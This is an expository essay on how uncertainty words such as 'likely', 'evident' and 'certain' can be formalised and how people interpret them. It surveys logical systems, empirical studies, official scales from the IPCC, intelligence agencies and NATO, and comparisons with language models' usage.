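- Every claim is at least as likely as a contradiction, and a contradiction is not as likely as a logical truth.
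- A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A but not B" is at least as likely as "B but not A".

The last condition lets us ignore whatever two claims have in common. *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals* (Holliday and Icard, 2013) gives the example of comparing "Brazil or Qatar will win the World Cup" with "the US or Qatar will win". Qatar is in both claims, so we only need to compare Brazil with the US.

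Every probability satisfies these conditions, but Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that some orderings satisfy them without matching any probability. Their counterexample has five possible outcomes, which we can think of as five horses, *a* to *e*, exactly one of which will win. An ordering can meet all of de Finetti's conditions and contain these four judgments about the winner:

| Less likely | More likely |
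|---|---|
| *d* | *a* or *c* |
| *b* or *c* | *a* or *d* |
| *a* or *e* | *c* or *d* |
| *a*, *c* or *d* | *b* or *e* |

If the horses had probabilities, the four on the left would add up to less than the four on the right. But each horse appears equally often on both sides, so the totals must be equal.

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's stronger condition excludes such cases. It applies to two equally long lists of claims that contain the same number of true claims however things turn out. If each claim in the first list except the last is no more likely than its partner in the second, then the last must be at least as likely as its partner. If an ordering of finitely many outcomes meets this condition and the basic ones, some assignment of probabilities always matches it.

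If Chisholm's reasonableness ordering made all beliefs comparable and met these conditions, we could replace it with probabilities without changing any comparison between beliefs. So anyone who thinks that "evident" isn't just a high probability has to reject at least one of these assumptions. An obvious one to reject is that all beliefs are comparable. *Plausibility Measures* (Friedman and Halpern, 2013) describes plausibility measures, which let some claims be incomparable, as the ones about Caesar and whales may be, and include probability and possibility measures as special cases.

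The robot can't work out from these two comparisons whether it is likely to reach the third floor: the door is more likely unlocked than locked, and the elevator is more likely working than broken. Both comparisons hold whether each claim has a probability of 0.8 or 0.6. If the claims are independent, the chance of both is 0.64 in the first case but only 0.36 in the second. The robot therefore needs a further comparison between getting there and not getting there. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of questions. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of answers, and an ordering has to rank all 16 sets of these combinations. Ten questions have 1,024 combinations and 2¹⁰²⁴ sets, far too many to write down.

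### What people's inferences show about the scale

Linguists have used inferences to find out what kind of scale "likely" is based on. For example, if rain is probable, and snow is at least as likely as rain, then snow is probable. Similarly, if it is probable that both the door and the elevator will work, then it is probable that the door will. The linguist Seth Yalcin compiled a list of such inferences, along with a few that are clearly bad. A good theory should validate all of the good inferences and none of the bad ones.

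Angelika Kratzer's influential theory fails this test. In it, people rank possible situations by how well each fits what is normal. One claim is at least as likely as another if, for every situation where the second is true, the first is true in some situation ranked at least as high. With a fair die, a one is at least as likely as a two and at least as likely as a three. The theory then implies that a one is at least as likely as "a two or a three", even though a one is only half as likely. The theory also allows another bad inference on the list, that if heads is at least as likely as tails, then heads is at least as likely as anything, including that 2 + 2 = 4.

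Holliday and Icard note that possibility measures have the same problem. Ranks must have it too, because "a two or a three" gets the smaller of the ranks of "a two" and "a three", and a longer list of numbers still gets only the smallest rank on the list. So an agent can use ranks to decide what to believe, but it shouldn't use them to decide when to tell people that one thing is "at least as likely as" another.

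Yalcin and Daniel Lassiter proposed that "likely" refers to probability, so one claim is at least as likely as another if its probability is at least as high. Under this definition, all thirteen good inferences that Holliday and Icard list are valid, and none of the three bad ones are.

That doesn't prove that speakers have probabilities in mind. Holliday and Icard show that a measure that meets only de Finetti's conditions passes the same tests. The inferences do suggest that likelihood accumulates over mutually exclusive alternatives, so "a two or a three" is more likely than "a two". To show that people rely on full probabilities, we would need to find out whether they also accept inferences based on the stronger condition, but few people have clear intuitions about those inferences.

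"Certain" seems to belong at the top of its scale, since people say "completely certain" but hardly ever "completely likely". If the scale is probability and people use "certain" strictly, to mean probability 1, then two claims that are each certain are also certain together. If they use it loosely, for any probability close enough to 1, it becomes another cut-off, and two claims can each meet it while their conjunction falls below it.

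"Evident" may need a scale other than likelihood. *Graded epistemic justification* (2020) applies the usual account of words like "tall" to "justified". On that account, a word applies above some threshold on a scale, which is height for "tall" and justification for "justified". If "evident" works the same way, a claim could be high on the likelihood scale and low on the evidence scale. A designer who wants an agent to use both "evident" and "certain" would have to give it both scales.

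### Words defined by arguments

Medical researchers took a different approach, partly because their data often didn't support any probability. *Strong & Weak Methods* (Fox, 1985) uses short logic programs to define words by the reasons for a claim. A claim is "possible" if none of its required conditions fails. It is "plausible" if it is possible and there is an argument for it, and "probable" if it is possible and there is *evidence* for it. So the existence of undiscovered subatomic particles can be plausible on mathematical grounds, even if nobody has observed any sign of them.

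In *Dialectic Reasoning with Inconsistent Information*, Elvang-Gøransson, Krause and Fox (1993) gave more exact definitions for a database that may contain contradictory facts. Each word in the table also requires everything in the rows above it.

| Word | What the database must allow |
|---|---|
| Supported | An argument for the claim, even from contradictory facts |
| Plausible | A consistent argument for the claim |
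| Probable | No consistent argument against the claim |
| Confirmed | No consistent argument against any fact that the argument uses |
| Certain | An argument that uses no facts at all, because the claim is a logical truth |

Suppose the robot's database contains the facts that the door is unlocked and that the elevator is working, and nothing against either. Both claims are then confirmed, and so is their conjunction, regardless of the probability of 0.8. The conjunction of two confirmed claims is always confirmed in this system, because if the facts supporting them conflicted, some of those facts would provide an argument against another.

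"Probable" doesn't carry over in the same way. Suppose one colleague tells the robot the elevator works and another tells it the elevator is broken. The robot also knows that if the elevator works, the guard is at the desk, and that if it is broken, a technician is in the building. "The guard is at the desk" is probable, because there is a consistent argument for it and none against it. "A technician is in the building" is probable for the same reason. But the robot can conclude that both statements are true together only by assuming that the elevator is both working and broken, so the conjunction is merely "supported", which is a weak status because contradictory facts support any claim.

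I think the definition of "confirmed" is the weakest part of this dictionary. If a passenger repeats a rumor that a bridge is closed and someone enters it as a fact, it is "confirmed" as long as nothing contradicts it. A hundred independent reports would not raise its status, but a single report that the bridge is open would lower it to "plausible". "Certain" is too strict, because "the light is red" can never be certain, however clearly anyone sees it.

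Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues partly fix this with priorities. In their example, a patient has stomach pain immediately after meals and again some time later. Immediate pain indicates a gastric ulcer, delayed pain indicates a duodenal ulcer, and the doctor assumes that the patient doesn't have both. Without priorities, each diagnosis is plausible and so is its negation. The doctor gives priority to the immediate pain because it is more prominent, and the gastric ulcer becomes the better supported diagnosis. They called their use of the words an "interesting experiment" and didn't claim to have captured what the words mean in English.

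*Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?* (Krause, Fox and Judson, 2013) describes a prototype from the 1990s that applied the idea to chemicals that might cause cancer. Animal tests use high doses, and mathematical models gave estimates of the risk at low doses that differed by many orders of magnitude. For aniline in guinea pigs, the program reported that the case was "equivocal". Fatty tissue would absorb the chemical easily, which was an argument that it was a risk, but the chemical was unlikely to turn into a form that causes cancer directly, which was an argument against. When the researchers changed the figure for absorption, the program reported "improbable" instead. In both cases the user could see the arguments and disagree.

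The program also calculated degrees of belief, which show how far its words can be from ordinary usage. For the "equivocal" case, the range was 0.68 to 0.76, which many people would call "likely". The numbers were only illustrations, but the mismatch could easily occur with real ones, because "equivocal" meant only that there were arguments on both sides. Krause and colleagues suggested comparing the total weight of the arguments for and against, or counting them. Weights would let evidence accumulate, but someone would have to choose them, and counting has the same fault as counting believers. They acknowledged that whether people would use the words this way was an open question.

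Regulators already used something similar. Krause and colleagues describe a scheme in which a "probable human carcinogen" was a chemical with sufficient evidence from animals and at least limited evidence from humans. The label described the state of the research, but a shopper who saw it on a list of ingredients could easily think it described their chance of getting cancer.

*Epistemically-Qualified Judgment* (Backman, 1992) defines four qualifiers, "certain", "almost certain", "plausible" and "doubtful", by the conditions that warrant using them, not the conditions that make the sentence true. A robot may be warranted in saying "it is plausible that the door is unlocked" even if it later finds the door locked and withdraws the judgment. Backman uses no numbers, arguing that numerical systems misrepresent the surface meaning of such phrases. This approach suits "evident" well, but a robot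 that knows only that a door is unlocked 80 percent of the time needs some other condition for choosing a phrase.

### Can these systems separate "evident" from "very likely"?

The lottery ticket and the parked car provide a simple test, because the claim that the car is in the lot may have a better standing than the claim that the ticket will lose, even if it is less probable. A cut-off on probability can't express this, but ranks can, in a way. Some ticket has to win and all the tickets are alike, so the agent gives rank 0 to each ticket's winning and has no belief about whether this one will lose. It can still firmly believe that the car is in the lot. But with ranks alone it can't report that the ticket is very likely to lose, so it would need a probability as well.

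The table applies the same test to each system and shows what happens to the robot's two claims.

| System | Input | The robot's two claims together | More independent evidence | "Evident" distinct from "very likely"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability cut-off, including Yalcin's and Lassiter's proposals | Probabilities, how the claims are related, and a cut-off | 0.64, so "likely" only if the cut-off is lower | Multiplies the odds | No |
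| Ranking functions | A rank for each situation, or if-then rules with strengths | Believed as firmly as each claim | Adds to the rank | Yes, but can't express "very likely" for a lottery ticket |
| Possibility theory | A degree from 0 to 1 for each situation | Necessity 0.8, if each claim has 0.8 | No settled rule | As for ranking functions |
| Comparative ordering | Comparisons between claims | Undecided without a further comparison | Has an effect only if it changes the comparisons | Only with a second ordering |
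| Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues' dictionary | Facts and rules, with optional priorities | "Confirmed", if nothing counts against either | No effect | Yes, but has no measure of likelihood |

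## What do people mean by uncertainty expressions, and can a dictionary fix it?

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a senior member of the CIA office that had drafted it, what odds the phrase meant. Kent had been thinking of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording the same question, and their answers ranged from about 20 to about 80 percent.

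Some of this disagreement may have been about Yugoslavia, not the phrase. Someone who expected an attack and someone who didn't could both have accepted "serious possibility", because it committed them to so little. But the phrase was unclear even on its own. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to choose percentages for a list of expressions without context. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70 percent of answers were within 10 points of the most common one. "Almost certainly", "probably" and "likely" all met this standard. For "serious possibility", the analysts' most common answer was 60 percent, but only 49 percent of them answered within 10 points of it.

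When a passenger says that something is "likely", an agent has to work out what they mean, as the official did with Kent's words. When the agent reports back, its own words can be misread, as Kent's were. The formal systems don't help with this, because somebody still has to decide which words go with which degrees.

### How to measure what a word means

The simplest way to find out what people mean by a word like "likely" is to ask them for one number. But if someone answers "75 percent", we can't tell whether they would also accept 65 percent. Asking for the lowest and highest numbers they would accept helps, although it treats every number in between as an equally good fit.

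A membership function avoids this by showing how well a word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, measured these functions by showing people two spinners with different chances and asking which one a word described better, and by how much. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, report that the functions then predicted which of two words the same people would say better described a single spinner.

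Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities*, used a quicker method. They asked for a lowest, best and highest number, and connected the three with straight lines. Suppose that for one passenger "likely" means at least 55 percent, ideally 75, and at most 90. The curve rises from 0 at 55 to 1 at 75, then falls back to 0 at 90. A probability of 65 percent is halfway up the rising side, so its membership is (65 − 55) / (75 − 55) = 0.5. For 80 percent, on the falling side, it is (90 − 80) / (90 − 75) = 0.67. If the passenger's numbers for "very likely" are 75, 90 and 100, the two words compare like this:

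| Probability | Fit of "likely" | Fit of "very likely" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 85% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 |

An agent should tell this passenger "likely" for an 80 percent chance and "very likely" for 85 percent, because the curves for the two words cross at 82.5 percent. When the passenger says "likely", the agent can turn the word into a number by averaging all the probabilities, weighted by how well the word fits each one. For this curve, the average is about 73 percent. A membership of 0.67 measures how well the word fits, not a 67 percent chance of anything, and the values on a curve don't have to add up to 1. A word can fit a probability perfectly even if that probability rarely comes up.

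Real curves differ in shape as well as position. In one experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, 67 percent of the curves for "unlikely" peaked somewhere above zero, while 25 percent fell steadily from zero. For people with a falling curve, "unlikely" is a fine description of a one-in-a-million engine failure. For people with a peaked curve, the word fits something like a 20 percent chance much better, so they might be alarmed to hear that their engine is "unlikely" to fail.

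Budescu and Wallsten mention two AI expert systems from the 1980s, RUM and MILORD, that each assigned fixed curves of this kind to nine terms. This lets a program compute with words, but it assumes that everyone means the same thing by a word in every situation.

### What the averages show

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected average meanings for 52 expressions from 20 studies, mostly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly from study to study. They also found that adding "very" or a negation roughly halves a word's distance from the relevant end of the scale. If "likely" averages 70 percent, "very likely" should be around 85, half as far from 100, and "unlikely" around 35, half as far from 0.

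"Certain" averaged 95 percent, but that is weak evidence that most people would call a 95 percent chance certain. Nobody can answer above 100, so even a few low answers pull the average below 100. In Wark's survey, the analysts' most common answer for "undoubtedly" was 100.

"Possible" was the exception, because it meant distinctly different things to different people. Kent describes a broad sense, in which anything that is neither certain nor impossible is possible, so any horse in a race of ten might win, "even the one with three legs". He also describes a narrower sense, in which "possible" means a fairly low chance, below "probable". If half of a group has 50 percent in mind and the other half 10 percent, the average is 30 percent, which nobody meant.

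Kent wanted to reserve the word for important possibilities whose odds nobody could estimate. That convention would help an agent that has no estimate to give, but a listener who doesn't know it may well think the agent means the chance is low.

In a later meta-analysis, *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) combined 21 articles from 1967 to 2018 and calculated means for 35 expressions, from 7 percent for "impossible" to 95 percent for "definite". They conclude that there is a consensus across studies, but "consensus" seems too strong. The studies differed significantly for 29 of the 35 expressions, and Mosteller and Youtz had put "impossible" at 1 percent, not 7. The combined means are still reasonable starting points for an agent that knows nothing about its listener.

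Even if the averages agreed, individuals might still differ. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, 1989) describes an experiment with 115 people that measured 18 expressions with single numbers, with ranges, and by asking which expressions suited a given number. The three methods agreed closely, so the method probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Yet Vogel and colleagues note that individual estimates for "likely" in that study ran from 50 to 95 percent.

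The largest dataset comes from an online quiz that asked people to give percentages for phrases and to choose which of two phrases conveyed the higher probability. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (Kucharski) reports over 150,000 judgments from more than 5,000 people. What appears to be the same data, in *Tidy Tuesday* (seanthimons, 2026), contains 98,306 percentages for 19 phrases. The percentages varied most for "realistic possibility", although British intelligence officially uses it to mean a 40 to 50 percent chance. People split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely.

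These people chose to take a quiz about probability words, so they may not be typical. More than half of their percentages were multiples of 10, which makes small differences between phrases hard to interpret. An agent would therefore gain nothing by choosing "could" over "might" to convey a slightly different chance.

### Do people disagree, or is each person vague?

Suppose ten people each use "likely" for one exact probability, but their numbers range from 60 to 90 percent. Another ten all use it for anything from 60 to 90 percent and simply pick a number in that range when asked. The two groups' answers could look the same on a chart, but the difference matters for an agent that wants to know what a listener means by the word. It can learn how each listener uses "likely", and some researchers have tried this, but it can't find an exact meaning for people in the second group because they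 don't have one.

People use an uncertainty word to mean a range of probabilities, and the range varies from person to person. When Wallsten and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability that a word could mean, the median range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". But people who translate the same words into numbers twice give fairly similar answers. Budescu and Wallsten cite studies of soldiers, psychologists and schoolchildren in which answers varied far more between people than within one person.

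People are less consistent when they choose uncertainty words than when they interpret them. In one experiment, 20 people described 11 spinners six times each and used 111 different phrases. In about half of the cases, the probabilities that a phrase was used for varied more within one person than between people. This suggests that an agent could learn fairly reliably how a passenger interprets "likely", but would find it harder to learn what the passenger means when saying it.

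People agree most on the meaning of phrases for probabilities near 0, 50 and 100 percent, such as "practically impossible" and "even odds". They agree less on the words in between, which an unsure agent usually needs.

Numbers are a little vague too. When people marked the meaning of numerical forecasts on a scale without numbers, they marked a range instead of a point, though a narrower range than for words. A listener may reasonably take "70 percent" to mean "roughly 70 percent" if it comes from someone's judgment.

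### How the situation changes the meaning

In rain forecasts, the US National Weather Service allows "slight chance" only for 10 or 20 percent, "chance" for 30 to 50, and "likely" for 60 or 70. Yet even its forecasters gave "chance" different meanings when researchers asked them about medicine. On average, they took it to mean 39 percent for an ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18 percent for a flu shot having life-threatening effects.

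They were presumably drawing on the base rate, which is how common something is in general. Sprains are common, whereas life-threatening reactions to flu shots are rare. Similarly, people give a higher number for "probable" when it describes the chance of snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. In an experiment with nine expressions, changing the base rate shifted their meanings by more than 11 points on average.

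It makes sense for a listener to adjust for the base rate if the speaker has ignored it. But suppose an agent has already accounted for how rare snow is in October, estimates a 60 percent chance, and says "snow is probable". A listener who thinks "yes, but it's only October" may lower the estimate to 50 percent, counting the same fact twice. The agent could prevent this by saying "snow is probable, even for October".

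The meaning of an uncertainty expression also depends on the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, "even chance" fits 50 percent best, but with four it fits 25 percent best. A passenger who asks which of four routes will be fastest and hears that the first has "an even chance" could easily think the agent means 25 percent when it means 50.

The evidence is less clear on how the severity of an outcome affects a word's meaning. Budescu and Wallsten describe one set of experiments in which people gave higher numbers when the same word described a more serious medical problem. Another study found lower numbers for some expressions when they described more serious problems, perhaps because such problems tend to be rarer. In a third, cancer patients gave similar numbers whether the word described death or illness.

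Bonnefon (2006) attributes the higher numbers to politeness. Someone who says "It is possible you will have to pay for my lunch" is gently making an unwelcome claim, not a forecast. A patient who thinks a doctor is being tactful might take "possible" to mean a higher probability than it would in a weather report. If people don't expect tact from an AI agent, the same word could convey a lower probability coming from an agent than from a doctor.

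Listeners also tend to take uncertainty words to mean something closer to 50 percent than speakers intend. This happened in an experiment where one person in each pair saw a spinner and described its chances, and the other placed bets based on the description. In Wark's survey too, the policy officers who read intelligence reports gave lower numbers than the analysts who wrote them, for example 80 instead of 90 for "highly likely". An agent that uses "very likely" to mean 90 percent may therefore sound less sure than it is.

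The ranking of uncertainty expressions seems to vary little between languages. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions similarly but gave them considerably different probabilities. Mosteller and Youtz describe the effects of translation as mild. An agent that works in several languages could probably use the same ranking in all of them, but it should check the probabilities separately in each language.

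A full sentence doesn't necessarily settle what an uncertainty expression means. Wark found that the most common answers were nearly the same with and without a sentence. When political forecasters translated 14 expressions, they disagreed more about most of them after seeing them in real reports from their own organization. The reports contained other vague terms, such as "hostile activities", which the forecasters also had to interpret. A dictionary that defines "likely" would still leave readers of "hostile activities are likely" to decide which activities count as hostile.

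### Why "a small chance" isn't the same as "doubtful"

"There's a small chance the treatment will work" and "it's doubtful that the treatment will work" could both describe a 20 percent chance. But if we continued each sentence with "because", we would give a reason the treatment might work after the first and a reason it might not after the second. The phrases differ in directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to the event happening (positive) or not happening (negative). "A small chance" is positive and "doubtful" is negative.

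Directionality can change decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would be effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given both phrases the same probabilities. Dhami and Mandel likewise conclude in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that directionality lets verbal probabilities convey more than uncertainty and influence how people think and act.

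An agent therefore can't choose the right expression from a probability alone. All the expressions below zero on Giancola's scale of cognitive likelihood are negative, such as "unlikely" and "evidently not". If there is a modest risk that a bridge is closed, an agent limited to that scale could only tell a driver that a closure is "unlikely", when "there's some chance that the bridge is closed" might be the better warning. The better choice depends on how bad a mistake would be for the driver, which isn't part of the degree of belief.

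Some words also convey where an outcome ranks among the alternatives. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) asked people which outcomes they associate with each word, rather than which probability. People use "possible" for the highest outcomes and "certain" for the lowest. If an electric car's battery could last for three to six more hours, it is natural to say that it's certain to last three hours and that it's possible it will last six. A driver who hears "it's possible that the battery will last six hours" may correctly infer that it won't last seven. Replacing "possible" with a percentage would lose that information.

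People also disagree more about which numbers negative words stand for. In Wintle and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". To convey a 20 percent chance of rain precisely, an agent might do better to say "it is likely to stay dry" than "rain is unlikely", unless the rain is what matters.

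### Official dictionaries

After the confusion over Yugoslavia, Kent and a colleague tried to write a dictionary. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but decided their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. They then started with the odds instead and settled on five levels, from "almost certain" (93 percent, give or take about 6) to "almost certainly not" (7 percent, give or take about 5). Kent recalls that some colleagues liked the chart, but others laughed at it or argued that it gave language a false precision. The colleagues Kent nicknamed the "poets" wanted to keep phrases such as "may well". Kent gave up trying to have the chart printed in every report.

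Several organizations have since adopted such scales. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published the one that Budescu, Broomell and Por tested in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009). *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, by Ho, Budescu and colleagues, compares the US intelligence scale, known as ICD 203, with the one that Britain's Defence Intelligence used in 2015. NATO's 2016 scale appears in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

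| Expression | IPCC, 2007 | US intelligence | NATO, 2016 | UK Defence Intelligence, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | over 99% ("virtually certain") | 95–99% | no separate term | over 90% |
| Very likely or highly likely | over 90% | 80–95% | over 90% | 75–85% |
| Likely | over 66% | 55–80% | 60–90% | 55–70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 20–45% | 10–40% | 15–20% |
| Very unlikely or highly unlikely | under 10% | 5–20% | under 10% | under 10% |

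An event with an 82 percent chance is "likely" on the IPCC and NATO scales but "very likely" on the other two. The British scale has gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 72 percent has no official word for it. The IPCC's terms overlap, since "likely" covers anything over 66 percent and "very likely" covers anything over 90 percent. An agent that reads reports from several organizations would need to check who wrote each one before interpreting "likely".

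### Do readers follow the dictionary?

Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC scale on 223 volunteers from a university community. The volunteers read 13 sentences from or based on the 2007 report, such as one that called it "very likely" that heat waves and downpours would keep getting more common, and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some saw only the words, others could open the official scale at any time, and the rest saw a probability range printed beside each word.

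A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent, although it officially meant more than 90. Access to the scale helped only a little. Each reader also gave a lowest and highest value, and both fell within the official range 13 percent of the time without the scale and 19 percent with it. When the text contained no numbers, the median estimate was 33 percent for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Printing the ranges in the text lowered these medians to 24 and 17 percent, but the second was still well above the official limit of 10 percent for "very unlikely".

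Double negatives may have caused some of the confusion about "unlikely". To get enough examples, the researchers rewrote several statements as double negatives, such as one that it is unlikely that there has *not* been significant warming. A reader could easily lose track and report the chance of warming instead. Double negatives probably don't explain all of the confusion, because only one of the three sentences with "very unlikely" was rewritten, and the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term.

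In 2019, Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test of the US intelligence scale with 924 members of the public, mostly Australians. Fewer than half of the people who could open the scale ever did, and those who did typically opened it for only two of the eight statements. Another group could see the range by moving the mouse over the word, but fewer than half reported doing so. The only format that made a large difference was printing the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

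Mandel and Irwin tested whether a word such as "likely" adds anything when the numeric range is also given. Their 1,202 participants read an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 threatened civilians would survive or, in another version, die. The forecast gave the probability as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as the NATO range for that word, or as both. The table shows how often participants' best estimates fell within the NATO range in the two experiments.

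| What readers saw in the text | US scale, Wintle and colleagues | NATO scale, Mandel and Irwin |
|---|---|---|
| The word, with no scale | 59% | not compared |
| The word, with the scale available separately | 64% | 40% |
| The word, with the range on mouse-over | 65% | not tested |
| The word and the range | 82% | 69% |
| The range alone | not tested | 69% |

So the range alone worked as well as the range with the word. With the word alone, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50 percent. More than a third of those readers answered 49, 50 or 51, compared with 9 percent of those who saw both the word and the range. For some people, 50 may have meant "I don't know". The forecast may also have encouraged people to answer 50, because it was about *half* of the civilians, and readers who saw only words had nothing closer to a percentage in the sentence.

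About 31 percent of the people who saw only "60% – 90%" or "10% – 40%", with no uncertainty word, still gave a best estimate outside the range. Since they had no word to misunderstand, perhaps they gave their own opinion about the civilians or weren't paying attention. Either way, a better dictionary wouldn't fix some of the apparent failures of official dictionaries, because those failures don't come from the meaning of words.

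An agent can print a range beside the word every time, which human authors often resist. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that wrote numbers beside its words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts objected at first but got used to it. An agent can also adjust the range to what it knows about each claim. Budescu and colleagues suggest writing "likely (66%–85%)" for one claim and "likely (80%–90%)" for another. In their experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges understood the claims more precisely.

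If the range gives the probability, the agent can choose the word for its directionality. But it should choose deliberately, because the word may still imply advice despite the range.

### Building the dictionary from usage

An organization could adopt the meanings people already use instead of asking them to learn official ones. Ho and colleagues used more than 300 Americans' answers about what each phrase meant to draw a membership curve for each phrase. They set the boundary between neighboring phrases where the curves crossed, which was at 82.5 percent in the passenger's case.

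| Phrase | IPCC scale | Scale built from membership curves |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% |

They then checked how British and Australian readers had interpreted the phrases in sentences from an IPCC report. Between 40 and 50 percent of these readers' best estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with about 26 percent for the IPCC's ranges. That's a clear improvement, especially since the readers had access to the IPCC scale and had never seen the new one. But although the new scale better matches how readers already interpret the phrases, the experiment doesn't show that they would understand a report written with it.

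Some of the improvement comes from wider ranges, since an estimate is more likely to fall between 75 and 100 percent than between 90 and 100. But "very likely" then covers both a 76 percent chance and a 99 percent chance, which climate scientists often need to distinguish.

The new meaning of "likely" can also lead an agent to contradict itself. If the chance of rain is 45 percent, the chance of no rain is 55 percent, and this scale calls both "likely". An agent that takes "likely" to mean "more likely than not" would then believe both that it will rain and that it won't. Copying people's average usage would therefore make the agent reason worse. It could adopt the scale safely only by raising the lower limit of "likely" to 50 percent.

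That low limit may partly reflect who answered the questions, and a dictionary built from one group's usage can be wrong for another group. Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people what the phrases meant to them without any context, and the average best estimate for "likely" was 75 percent, at the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

Ho and colleagues had similar success with intelligence analysts. They built a scale from the ratings of 34 Canadian analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. It may be easier to find a scale that suits people who share a job than one that suits the public. A very small vocabulary may also work better than a large one. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review, identified five terms that laypeople and health professionals interpreted reliably. An agent could use such terms when they fit and give a number when none does.

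### What about "evident" and "beyond reasonable doubt"?

Researchers have measured what people mean by "likely" dozens of times but have hardly studied "evident". It isn't among the 35 expressions in Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis, which covers only expressions studied in at least four articles. Wark's survey of analysts did include "evidently". Their most common answer was 70 percent, the same as for "likely", but only 58 percent of them answered within 10 points of that.

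That is far below the position of "evident" in Chisholm's ranking, just under "certain". It also supports the suspicion that adding the word can weaken a statement. The analysts' most common answer for the plain verb "are" was 100, and 96 percent of them answered within 10 points of that. So "the planes are on the runway" conveyed near certainty, while adding "evidently" might have reduced that to something closer to "likely". Still, this is one old survey of specialists. People also often use "evidently" for a guess based on appearances, as in "evidently nobody's home", so "it is evident that" may be stronger.

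"Beyond reasonable doubt" comes from criminal law, where people have been reluctant to give it a number. Ho and colleagues note that most attempts to explain it use other vague phrases, such as "firmly convinced". They say this is partly because a number such as 90 percent could increase accountability and expose errors. If the standard were 90 percent and every conviction only just met it, one convicted person in ten would be innocent.

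Even a good estimate from jurors of what "beyond reasonable doubt" means might not suit an agent, because jurors may be reporting how sure they would have to be to send someone to prison. A person who asks a delivery robot whether its route is clear has much less at stake. If the robot used this phrase when there was a 36 percent chance that all twenty doors were open, it would have misled its listener on any plausible reading. But we can't tell from the jury's standard alone how high the chance should have been.

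Asking people for a percentage may be the wrong way to test what "evident" means. Only a minority of Wark's analysts marked "evidently" as impossible to express in numbers, but people can put a number on a word even if it is mainly about evidence. A better experiment would keep the probability the same and change the evidence. Researchers could tell two groups that a car is 95 percent likely to be in the parking lot, giving one group the reason that its owner has just seen it through the window and the other the reason that 95 percent of cars stay all day. If only the first group calls the car's presence "evident", no range of percentages will give an agent the meaning of the word.

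## Do language models mean the same by these words as people do?

Nobody wrote a definition of "likely" into a language model, so its designers can't look up what it means by the word, but they can ask it to give the word a percentage, as Wark asked the intelligence analysts. Several teams have done this and reached different conclusions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) found that models follow human usage closely, whereas *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 differed from people on most of the expressions tested. Much of the disagreement comes from what the teams asked the models and which people they compared the models with.

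### Eleven expressions without context

Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models one expression at a time, with no sentence around it, and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that an event described that way would happen. The models ranged from small ones that anyone can download to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered ten times per expression, and the researchers compared the averages with those that Mosteller and Youtz collected from studies of people.

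On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word, which fits its double meaning in English. For "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", the models gave almost exactly 0, 50 and 100.

Those three results are weaker evidence than they look, because the instructions had just explained that 0 means the event definitely won't happen, 50 is like a coin flip, and 100 means it definitely will. A model only had to match each of those expressions to the nearest line of the instructions, so the other eight expressions are a better test.

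For those expressions, both positive and negative, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did. This makes the models' meanings more symmetrical. If "unlikely" were the exact mirror image of "likely", the averages for the two words would add up to 100. They add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models. A scale like Giancola's, where "unlikely" is "likely" with a minus sign, fits this symmetry, but an agent that relies on the symmetry will slightly misread the people it talks to.

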